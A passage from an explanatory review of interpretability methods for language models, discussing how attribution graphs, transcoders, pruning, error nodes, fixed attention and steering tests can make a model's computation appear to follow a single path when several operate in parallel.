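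In other cases, it is unclear whether a model uses several paths. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features for the full rhyme. The joint review leaves open whether the model really combines these rough heuristics or the transcoder has split a single rhyme feature.

Addition is a better test because researchers have studied it with several methods. Attribution graphs show what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features, such as "_6 + _9", each covering a particular combination of inputs. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a smooth, helix-like curve and add them with a "Clock" algorithm that treats numbers as angles.

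Suppose we add 36 and 59 using two dials, one that goes round once every 10 and another that goes round once every 100. On the first dial, 36 is 0.6 of a turn past zero and 59 is 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which leaves the hand halfway round, at 5. On the second dial, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, which is 95. The second dial could give the whole answer if it were precise enough, but an error of one hundredth of a turn would change the answer by 1. The same error on the first dial would change its reading by only 0.1, so the first dial is better for the final digit.

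The joint review argues that transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometry, because their training preserves information but not shape. A few rotations could then appear in the graph as many separate cases, which would exaggerate the number of paths. But both accounts separate approximate size from the exact final digit. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. They also found important features that don't fit that method, such as one for numbers starting with 95, so the helix may not be a complete explanation either.

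There is also a mathematical reason to expect something like a lookup table. For the problem *x* + *y*, a transcoder feature's total input before its threshold has the form *h*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*) + *v*(*y*) + *c*, where each number makes its own contribution. It follows that:

*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4)

If a feature adds a contribution from each of two numbers, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals must be positive. At least one of the other two totals must then be positive as well, which would make the feature wrongly active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Such a feature therefore can't detect a sum in one step, and the model needs a layer of more specific features in between. Ameisen and colleagues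 point out that the same limit applies to neurons that add up their inputs in this way. It does not apply directly to models such as Llama, whose neurons multiply two such totals together.

### Tracing neurons instead

Another way to test the objection is to leave out the transcoder and trace the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each circuit by *m*, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, while replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average:

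Faithfulness = (*m*<sub>circuit</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>) / (*m*<sub>model</sub> − *m*<sub>empty</sub>)

Here "empty" means that averages replace every unit. A second score, completeness, applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, and a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both. Circuits of this size are as sparse as those built from trained features, which goes against the usual view that neurons are poor units for explanation.

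But a circuit with few neurons can still have many paths. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections, starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

They also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the model and found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" groups together contain only seven neurons. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, so "capital" and "say a capital" matter here too.

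For addition, Feucht and colleagues narrowed the main computation down to 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum modulo a different number, such as 2, 5 or 10. The study did not use a transcoder, so these parallel computations cannot be a product of one.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked at how the two kinds of unit correspond. In 13 open transcoders, they found features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single neuron. These are a minority of all features, but in late layers they often account for more than half of the activity. The remaining features are less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values, then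 looked for features that appeared in both:

| Features in each transcoder | Features with a close match in the other run | Their share of all feature activity |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 22% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 14% |

At every size, most of the activity came from features with no close match in the second run, so two researchers who trained the same transcoder with different random seeds could trace different paths for the same output.

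Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested transcoder features for addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the contributions of the features that match the 28 addition neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features contributed to the same part of the model's activity but had no strong effect, and the researchers consider them an artefact of training. A transcoder graph of addition therefore probably shows more paths than the model has. Even without the extra features, several clusters of neurons still work in parallel.

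Transcoder features sometimes give a simpler picture than neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings became active. The transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red.

### Where one path may dominate

The most likely candidates are tasks where the answer is already in the prompt. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output and to features that promote that word. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the best route in copying and lookup tasks is nearly always a single jump. This short chain leaves out how attention selected "Sally" from the other words, which is the more interesting part of the computation.

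Simple grammar may also run on several paths. In the older language model that Lu and colleagues studied, the strongest path carried nearly half of the positive effect when a singular subject came immediately before its verb, but far less when a phrase separated them.

The sequence "six months after August, so 14, so February" also describes the computation fairly well. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer predictably, with over 95% success, by altering the model's representation of the starting month just before the MLP in layer 18. When they altered it just after the MLP, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the MLP had already combined the month with the number to be added. Most of the computation seems to pass through this MLP, even though several clusters of neurons work in parallel there. But to change the answer by altering the sum, the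 researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength. They suggest that the features for the sum may not, on their own, fully override what later layers do.

No single path is likely to dominate in 36 + 59, the acronym or the Michael Jordan prompt, because each path supplies something the others lack. For Dallas, the route through Texas may well be stronger than the shortcuts, but neither the Claude study nor the Gemma study measured how much each contributes.

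## What do pruning and error terms remove before anyone reads the graph?

Researchers usually read a pruned attribution graph, which typically leaves out about nine in ten nodes and more than 99% of the edges. Pruning can make a chain look more dominant than it is, but it doesn't reduce a graph to a single chain, and researchers can usually undo it by changing a threshold. Other losses are harder to undo because they affect even the full graph. It doesn't explain its error nodes or why attention moved information from one word to another, and it leaves out inactive features.

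### The pruning procedure

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Calculate each node's influence on the output, summed over all paths. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, take an average weighted by their probabilities.
2. Rank the nodes by influence and add up their influences from the top of the list. Keep nodes until the running total reaches about 80% of the sum for all nodes, then delete the rest along with their edges.
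3. Normalise the surviving edges again and recalculate the influences.
4. Score each surviving edge by multiplying its weight by the influence of the node it leads to.
5. Rank the edges by score and keep those that make up about 98% of the total.

Ameisen and colleagues set their pruning thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they call the choice arbitrary. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, depending on the length of the prompt. Deleting nodes probably accounts for much of the drop in edges. If edges were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would leave about a hundredth of the edges, and edge pruning would then remove four-fifths of those.

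Because node influences overlap, the 80% threshold does not mean that the surviving nodes account for 80% of the output. For example, the path from Dallas through Texas and "say Austin" enters the sum three times. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the percentage of influence that pruning removes.

For longer prompts, researchers can avoid building the full graph. The program starts from the output and repeatedly traces the inputs of the nodes that look most influential so far, until it has explored a set number of them. It treats the unexplored nodes as errors. A reader can't recover the missing parts by changing a threshold, because the program never computed them.

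### How a group of weak features disappears

The ranking considers each node separately, so it can delete a group of weak features that matters a great deal as a whole. The invented Dallas graph, in which the chain through Texas carries 12% of the influence, shows how this happens. These are its nodes in order of influence:

| Node | Influence on "Austin" | Running total, as a share of the sum for all nodes |
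|---|---|---|
| "Say Austin" | 0.40 | 23% |
| Texas | 0.35 | 43% |
| Dallas | 0.35 | 63% |
| Error feeding the output | 0.15 | 71% |
| "Say a capital" | 0.10 | 77% |
| Other tokens | 0.07 | 81% |
| Error feeding Texas | 0.07 | 85% |
| Error feeding "say Austin" | 0.06 | 89% |
| Ten weak features | 0.02 each | 100% |

The first five nodes survive, because the sixth would take the total past 80%. All ten weak features disappear, even though together they supply 20% of the output. A single feature with the same contribution would have ranked fourth and survived. Whether a contribution survives therefore depends partly on how finely the transcoder divides it, and a concept that a large transcoder spreads over many specific features is more likely to be pruned.

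The chain's share of the output after pruning depends on what happens to the contributions of the deleted nodes. One option is to count them as error, which leaves the chain's share unchanged. Another is to ignore them and rescale the remaining edges, as the procedure does before it ranks the edges:

| Share of the influence on "Austin" | Full graph | Pruned, deleted nodes counted as error | Pruned, remaining edges rescaled |
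|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, Texas, "say Austin" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| All paths from Dallas | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Error | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Rescaling more than doubles the chain's share, because pruning removed Texas's other inputs and the weak features that also fed the output. Dallas now appears to supply everything Texas receives. The error share falls, which makes the graph look better explained than it was before pruning. Anyone who reports a path's share should therefore calculate it from the full graph, or count what pruning removed as error.

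### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features and tokens, as opposed to errors. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the formulas. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output *t* that starts at the tokens of the prompt:

Replacement = Σ<sub>e</sub> *B*<sub>te</sub>

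Here *e* runs over the embedding nodes, and *B* is the influence matrix. Every path starts at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score includes only the influence of paths that run from a token to the output, and the rest of the influence starts at error nodes.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node *v* that has inputs, *f*<sub>v</sub> is the fraction of its input that comes from features or tokens. The score is the average of these fractions, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

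Completeness = Σ<sub>v</sub> *B*<sub>tv</sub> *f*<sub>v</sub> / Σ<sub>v</sub> *B*<sub>tv</sub>

The output has a weight of 1. This score gives partial credit to a graph whose important nodes have mostly understood inputs, even if few paths can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

Suppose every step in a graph receives 15% of its input from errors. The graph's completeness is 0.85 however long its paths are. If all its paths have three edges, its replacement score is only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61, because errors can enter at each step.

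For example, Ameisen and colleagues built two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their research model completes with "telephone". One used a cross-layer transcoder and the other used per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores were similar, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Longer paths in the per-layer graph probably explain most of the gap in replacement scores.

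The replacement score is the more useful number for a one-path account because it limits the combined share of all paths that start in the prompt. With a score of 0.37, no single path from a word to the output could carry more than 37% of the influence, and in practice many paths would share that 37%.

Ameisen and colleagues also use the scores to measure the cost of pruning, by counting the deleted nodes as error. They did this for one acronym prompt at four thresholds:

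| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The last 27 nodes give a completeness of 0.58, and adding 209 more raises it by only 0.29. This is a good argument for pruning, since a reader who studies about a tenth as many nodes still has two-thirds of the completeness. But the default graph attributes 30% of its important nodes' input to sources that a reader cannot see. Some of that input was never explained, and some comes from features that the researchers could have examined.

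An error score can understate how much activity pruning removed, because positive and negative contributions from deleted nodes can cancel. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues add each deleted node's output to the error node at the same layer and token position, and take absolute values only afterwards. If two deleted features share an error node and contribute +3 and −2 to a target, the error node's contribution rises by 1. Taking the absolute value of each feature's contribution first would give a total of 5.

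### Pruning still leaves many paths

Ameisen and colleagues report that even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The number of paths can be far larger. Suppose a graph has five layers of 20 features, each feature is connected to every feature in the next layer, and every feature in the last layer is connected to the output. This graph has only 1,620 edges but 3.2 million paths from the first layer to the output.

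In the invented Dallas graph, all four paths from Dallas survive pruning, as does the contribution from "say a capital", so a reader could still see that the chain through Texas was not the only route. The graphs of real prompts in earlier examples kept their parallel paths too, including the three for the acronym "DAG". If an account of one of these graphs describes a single chain, someone must have chosen that chain after pruning, usually while drawing a diagram of supernodes or turning the diagram into a sentence.

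Researchers can keep the graph small by training the transcoder to activate fewer features on each token, or by pruning afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues compared mixtures of the two at a given final graph size and found that moderate pruning gave better replacement scores than no pruning or too much pruning. They recommend training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needs, then pruning the rest. A very sparse transcoder would give a graph that is already easy to read, but it would move more of the computation into error nodes, and changing the pruning threshold could not recover it.

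### Parts that matter only together

A component with a low score can also be important because of its effect on other components. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found an example in GPT-2 Small, which they describe in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They gave the model sentences such as "When Dylan and Ryan went to the store, Dylan gave a popsicle to", where the next word should be "Ryan".

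Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. Name mover heads copy a name from the sentence to the output, while S-inhibition heads stop them from copying the subject, "Dylan". The name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to copy the right name, although the S-inhibition heads do not supply it themselves.

Gu and colleagues compared three ways of finding this circuit. The first, attribution patching, uses a gradient to estimate how much the output would change if each connection were removed, and keeps the connections with the highest scores. The second, edge pruning, adjusts a mask over all the connections at once, trying to keep the outputs close to the original model's while removing a set proportion of connections. The third is a hybrid that uses attribution patching to remove only the least promising connections, then applies edge pruning to the rest. In each case,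 the final circuit left out about 94% of the connections:

| Method | Agreement with the circuit found by hand | Preference for the correct name (logit difference) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

Attribution patching missed some of the S-inhibition heads because it gave them low individual scores. The hybrid kept the four that Gu and colleagues highlight. Its first stage had a generous threshold, so these heads survived until the second stage, which could account for how components work together.

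This result does not show that attribution graphs lose the same kind of component. Gu and colleagues studied one task in one small model, and their units were whole attention heads and MLPs. Their scores also differed from influence in an attribution graph, which includes indirect effects through other features. But if a feature works only by changing attention patterns, an attribution graph would not count that effect either.

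Duplicate paths create another problem for methods that look for the smallest working circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two identical, separate paths, either of which could produce the answer alone. A search that rewards small circuits would keep one path and discard the other, because the output stays the same without it. Researchers could find both by testing combinations of components, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

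Pruning by influence is less likely to remove only one of two equally strong duplicates, because both have the same influence and are normally kept or removed together. If researchers instead choose the smallest set of nodes that preserves the output, they may end up with a single chain even when the model has two, because this method minimizes the number of nodes.

### What error nodes hide

Pruning less restores deleted features, but it doesn't make error nodes traceable, because they have no inputs in the graph. Their activity is part of the output of a real MLP layer, so it depended on the prompt and on earlier layers, but the graph doesn't record how. In the invented Dallas example, 35% of the influence on "Austin" can be traced to Dallas and 28% to error nodes. The graph therefore cannot narrow Dallas's true share beyond a range of 35%, if none of the error nodes' activity came from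 Dallas, to 63%, if all of it did.

Error nodes can hide almost the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware, garbled with scrambled letters and random capitals, and the model refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

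Nothing in the graph supports the first step of a plausible story here, such as "the model recognised a request for malware, so it refused". In less extreme cases, a reader may not notice the gap. If one large input comes from a clearly labelled feature and another from an error node, only the labelled feature can appear in a story.

Error nodes are not confined to unusual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases they are too common for researchers to trace the important circuits at all. Zhuo and colleagues measured how much influence passed through features in Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, using 100 prompts and four versions of a cross-layer transcoder. The versions differed in how they limited the number of active features:

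| How the transcoder limits active features | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty for each active feature (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One total shared across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One total shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

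The last version, which Zhuo and colleagues propose, can use more features in the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. It had the best scores, but 38% of the influence on the output still started at error nodes. Completeness was about 0.90, so a reader who saw only that score might think the graph explained nearly everything.

The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which gave the influence more paths to follow. A replacement score can therefore be higher because the explained part of the computation is spread across more paths, which makes an account of only one path less representative.

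A good replacement score also doesn't mean that the replacement model works like the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the score as a measure of how well transcoders reconstruct each layer, which they distinguish from how closely the replacement model's predictions match the original's when it runs without error terms to correct it. When Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's predictions, the predictions became more similar, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

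### Attention held fixed

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so these patterns do not add to the error share, but the graphs cannot explain them either. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. For example, the graphs for the Aunt Sally prompt and the multiple-choice question about the Second World War show what the model copied but not why it chose that word or letter.

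Words that affect only attention can almost vanish from a graph. "National" had very little influence on the output in the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The researchers suspect that the word matters mainly by changing where the model attends. If so, the graph cannot measure that effect, and pruning would remove the word for having little influence.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill in this step. An attention head decides how much one position should draw on another by calculating a score from the model's activity at both positions:

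score = *x*<sub>q</sub><sup>T</sup> *W*<sub>QK</sub> *x*<sub>k</sub>

Here *x*<sub>q</sub> is the activity at the position receiving information (the query), *x*<sub>k</sub> is the activity at the position supplying it (the key), and *W*<sub>QK</sub> is a fixed matrix for that head. If we write each activity as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus error and constant terms. With 100 active features at each position, there would be 10,000 pairs.

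For Aunt Sally, the important pairs suggested that the heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could detect at "Sally", Claude stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. An earlier set of heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt by connecting it to the word "Aunt" before it.

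This explains much more than a direct edge from "Sally" to "Sally", but it also adds parallel routes. When the aunt was called Mary Sue, Kamath and colleagues found that one pair of features matched "Mary" with the token after "Mary", while another matched names of aunts and uncles. Both helped the model choose "Sue". They call even this description a dramatic oversimplification, because several other pairs also contributed. A graph with fixed attention combines all these reasons into one unexplained edge, so it can make the computation look more like a single path than it is.

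Fixed attention can also hide why two answers differ. Claude answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Information from features at "banana" helped determine both answers, but the attention heads explained why the answers differed, and differences between those features did not. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another set did so when it did not, and each set turned what it copied into a different signal. Changing the colour features that these heads received could switch the answer from "Yes" to "No".

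For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to features marking the correct answer. They could change the model's choice by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option. But when they tried to trace the earlier step, in which the model marked 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

### Features that stayed silent

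The graph also leaves out features with zero activity, even though a feature may be inactive because something suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues mention that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about someone it recognises, it does so partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive. The same mechanism can help explain why a model invents an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

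The edges that suppressed these features don't appear in the graph either. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect that it matters, but there may be tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active in at least one prompt from each pair. Researchers need a good idea of what to compare, so they lose some of the advantage of a method that can reveal mechanisms nobody expected.

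### Adding attention to the graph

Including attention in the graph may increase the error share, because researchers have to replace another part of the model with an imperfect copy. To do this, Kamath and colleagues considered training a version of a transcoder for attention layers, finding features in the output of each attention layer, or finding features in the residual stream after every layer. The first two approaches led to graphs dominated by error nodes, because errors accumulated from one layer to the next.

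They chose the third, which keeps errors smaller. But the edges no longer pass through MLP layers in the simple, additive way they do with transcoders, so they may be harder to interpret and may hold only for a narrow range of inputs.

OpenMOSS, an interpretability team at Fudan University, has taken an approach closer to the first. Its complete replacement models, dated to February 2026 in its *Llamascopium* release notes, use transcoders for the MLP layers and Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) for the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Lorsa as similar to a transcoder. Lorsa learns to predict an attention layer's output using many small attention heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head can then have its own node and, ideally, its own label.

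Neuronpedia, where people can create and explore attribution graphs, now offers these models for Qwen3-1.7B. The announcement, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), includes a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes. Selecting one of these nodes shows the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another, so a reader can investigate why information moved from Dallas as well as what moved.

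The announcement gives no error shares, so it does not show whether OpenMOSS has avoided the problem that Kamath and colleagues encountered. Comparing error shares alone between graphs with and without attention nodes would be misleading, because a graph that copies attention from the original model has no attention errors but leaves attention unexplained. A complete replacement model could therefore have more error and still explain more of the computation.

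Some researchers avoid replacement models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which uses a single run of the original model to identify the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does. ACC++ doesn't use a transcoder, so it has no reconstruction errors, but its signals are small groups of directions in the model's activity, which researchers still have to interpret.

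Another option is to train the model further so that most of its attention connections have no effect, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. The retrained GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions than the original to account for 90% of an average edge in an attribution graph. In a graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads did work that involved more than forty in the original. The graph is easier to read because the retrained model has fewer routes, so a short account of it may not be true of the original model.

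## Does a successful intervention show that the narrated path is the mechanism?

Researchers usually check an account such as "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" by changing one step inside the original model and watching the later steps. If they respond as the graph predicts, that is good evidence that the steps are connected. But it doesn't show that the chain carries most of the effect or that it would work without the rest of the model, because the change affects every path that runs through the altered step.

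### How a steering test works

Ameisen and colleagues test most of their graphs by steering, which means setting a group of features to a chosen level while the original model runs. For the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", a test of the "Digital" supernode has five steps:

1. Multiply the activation of every feature in the supernode by a factor, in this case −1.
2. Work out how this changes the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers, and hold those outputs at their new values.
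3. Run the remaining layers normally, but keep the attention patterns from the original run.
4. Measure the activity of each later supernode as a fraction of its original activity.
5. Compare the model's output probabilities before and after.

The results were consistent with the graph. Inhibiting the features for each word weakened the features for that word's first letter, and inhibiting the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, which depend on both.

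Some of this agreement comes from the procedure. The test holds attention fixed, as the graph does, so if feature A has a positive edge to feature B, inhibiting A will almost always weaken B. Ameisen and colleagues say such direct effects are "nearly forced" to appear. The effects are guaranteed if the altered range ends at the layer where B reads its input. Effects later in the chain are more informative because the graph's predictions about them can fail. For example, if B excites C and C promotes the output, the graph predicts that inhibiting A will also weaken C and the output.

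The researchers also have to choose where the altered range ends. They hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, which overwrites some or all of the knock-on effects inside it. The "Analytics" features, for example, act mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and beyond, so a range that covers those layers would hide most of their effect. Ameisen and colleagues try several end layers and report the one with the largest effect on the output. This is a reasonable way to find an effect that a badly chosen layer would hide, but the largest of several measurements is a poor estimate of the feature's usual importance.

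### Why negative steering exaggerates a contribution

Switching a feature off means multiplying its activation by 0. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative factors to change the model's answer, probably because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. If a feature contributes *c* to a logit and its effect is linear, multiplying its activation by *M* changes the logit by:

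(*M* − 1) × *c*

Multiplying a feature's activation by 0 removes its contribution once, by −1 twice, and by −5 six times. In the acronym graph, inhibiting "say _A" had only a minor effect at −1, but the researchers did see an effect at −5. The stronger test shows which way the feature pushes the output, but the size of the effect doesn't measure the feature's share of the normal computation. Large negative values may also put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

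Steering one supernode also tests more than one path. In the invented Dallas graph, inhibiting Dallas disturbs all the paths that start there, which carry 35% of the influence on the output, not just the 12% that runs through Texas and "say Austin". To isolate the part that passes through Texas, a researcher could inhibit Dallas twice, once letting Texas respond and once holding Texas at its normal level, and compare the results. The difference would still combine two paths, because Texas promotes "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin".

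### How well do the graphs predict interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader check, comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, and few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. However, the comparison ignored the sign of each effect, so it doesn't test whether the graph was right about which features excite or suppress each other. It also doesn't test individual paths, because many paths can connect the same pair of features.

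The local replacement model matches the original less closely as a change passes through more layers. The researchers made the same small changes in both models and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. As the discrepancies compounded over later layers, the direction of the replacement model's response gradually became less accurate, and its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this is partly because the local replacement model holds its normalisation factors fixed, while the original adjusts them.

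A graph is therefore more reliable about what happens a few layers after a change than about a long chain from the prompt to the output. Testing each link separately does not fully solve this, because the errors that matter most build up along the chain.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

A study from Goodfire shows how a short account can pass a demanding test and still leave out most of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They did not use a transcoder. Instead, they split each of the model's own weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

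*W* ≈ Σ<sub>c</sub> *u*<sub>c</sub> *v*<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup>

The vector *v*<sub>c</sub> sets what a subcomponent responds to, and *u*<sub>c</sub> sets what it adds to the result. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the whole model.

The goal of training is to find subcomponents such that only a few matter on any given input and the rest can be ablated in any combination without changing the output. Some of the combinations used in training are random, and others come from an adversary, a search procedure that finds the partial ablations that damage the output most.

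Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this is needed. Suppose a decomposition had one made-up component for each training input, which reproduced the model's answer to that input alone. The decomposition would pass a test that switched off every component except the one for the current input, but it would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about how the model works. Requiring the answer to stay the same when other combinations of components are switched off rules this out, because the made-up components would interfere with one another.

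They then traced a prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". When they looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction with everything else switched off, they found six, in two pathways:

- Four subcomponents carry information about the princess being female to the position of "lost", through the first MLP layer and the last attention layer.
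- Two subcomponents in a later MLP layer detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns.

The story "princess, so female, so her" describes the first pathway well, and an ordinary intervention supports it. Ablating the last subcomponent on that pathway in the full model changed the top prediction to "his".

They also pruned a graph to withstand the adversary, and it kept 150 subcomponents. The strongest parts of its top two pathways were almost exactly the six in the small graph. The two graphs gave similar results until the adversary chose what to ablate:

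| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6 kept | Probability of "her", 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly ablated at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Partly ablated by the adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

With everything else off, the six subcomponents gave "her" a higher probability than the intact model did. This should make a reader suspicious, because an accurate copy of the computation would reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its answer. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six are enough to promote "her" but can't suppress other pathways that favour different words. Switching off the rest of the model removes those pathways too, but the adversary can leave them on and remove whatever normally suppresses them.

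The six subcomponents in the small graph also predicted "her" after "The lady lost", again with a probability of 0.895, although this fell to 0.275 under random ablation. For "The prince lost", the researchers found another set of six that predicted "his", and a graph of 160 that withstood the adversary better. When they ran the princess sentence through the prince's six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default and that the model needs evidence to override it. An account that mentions only the princess leaves out this default.

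The bracket prompt gave a similar result. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning without an adversary left a graph of 14 subcomponents, and pruning with one left 158. The 14-subcomponent graph predicted ">" correctly with everything else turned off but failed completely under adversarial ablation.

Whether one group of subcomponents in this example looks essential or irrelevant depends on the test. Ablating the relevant outputs of the second attention layer in the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Ablating them in the 158-part graph, with everything outside the graph switched off, left the probability at about 1.

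### Is the larger number too high?

A successful intervention may show that the narrated path is the mechanism, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that an adversary can exploit random noise in circuitry the model is not using. For example, 1,000 irrelevant parts might have no net effect because half each raise a logit by 0.01 and the other half each lower it by 0.01. The effects of ablating parts at random would nearly cancel out too. But an adversary could lower the logit by 5 by switching off only the 500 parts that raise it. Researchers would then have to keep many of these parts in the graph to protect the answer, even though none of them contributes anything useful.

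The researchers have not settled how much robustness to demand. They suggest considering which ablations someone might realistically want to perform and which inputs matter for that purpose. The graph with 150 subcomponents still fell from 0.586 to 0.443 under adversarial ablation, so it may also leave out relevant computation. The true number could be above or below 150, and the evidence so far comes from a few prompts in one very small model.

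A robust graph also doesn't explain the whole computation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone, because the graph records how strongly one part influenced another, not the function connecting them. Their result is still a serious problem for short accounts. They believe it applies to any method that finds a small circuit by switching off everything else, which includes much of the earlier circuit research.

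### When the effects of two ablations do not add up

If two parts of a model each contribute to an answer, it seems natural to measure each one's share by removing it. The bracket prompt shows why this can go wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the two subcomponents with the largest direct contributions to ">", first separately and then together. The probabilities below are theirs, while the drops and sums are calculated here:

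| Ablated | Probability of ">" | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | | |
| One subcomponent | 0.158 | 0.389 | 1.862 |
| The other subcomponent | 0.243 | 0.304 | 1.325 |
| Sum of the two single drops | | 0.693 | 3.187 |
| Both together | 0.046 | 0.501 | 3.221 |

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On the probability scale, the single drops add up to 0.693, which is much more than the joint drop of 0.501 and more than the starting probability of 0.547. On the log-odds scale, they add up to 3.19, almost the same as the joint drop of 3.22.

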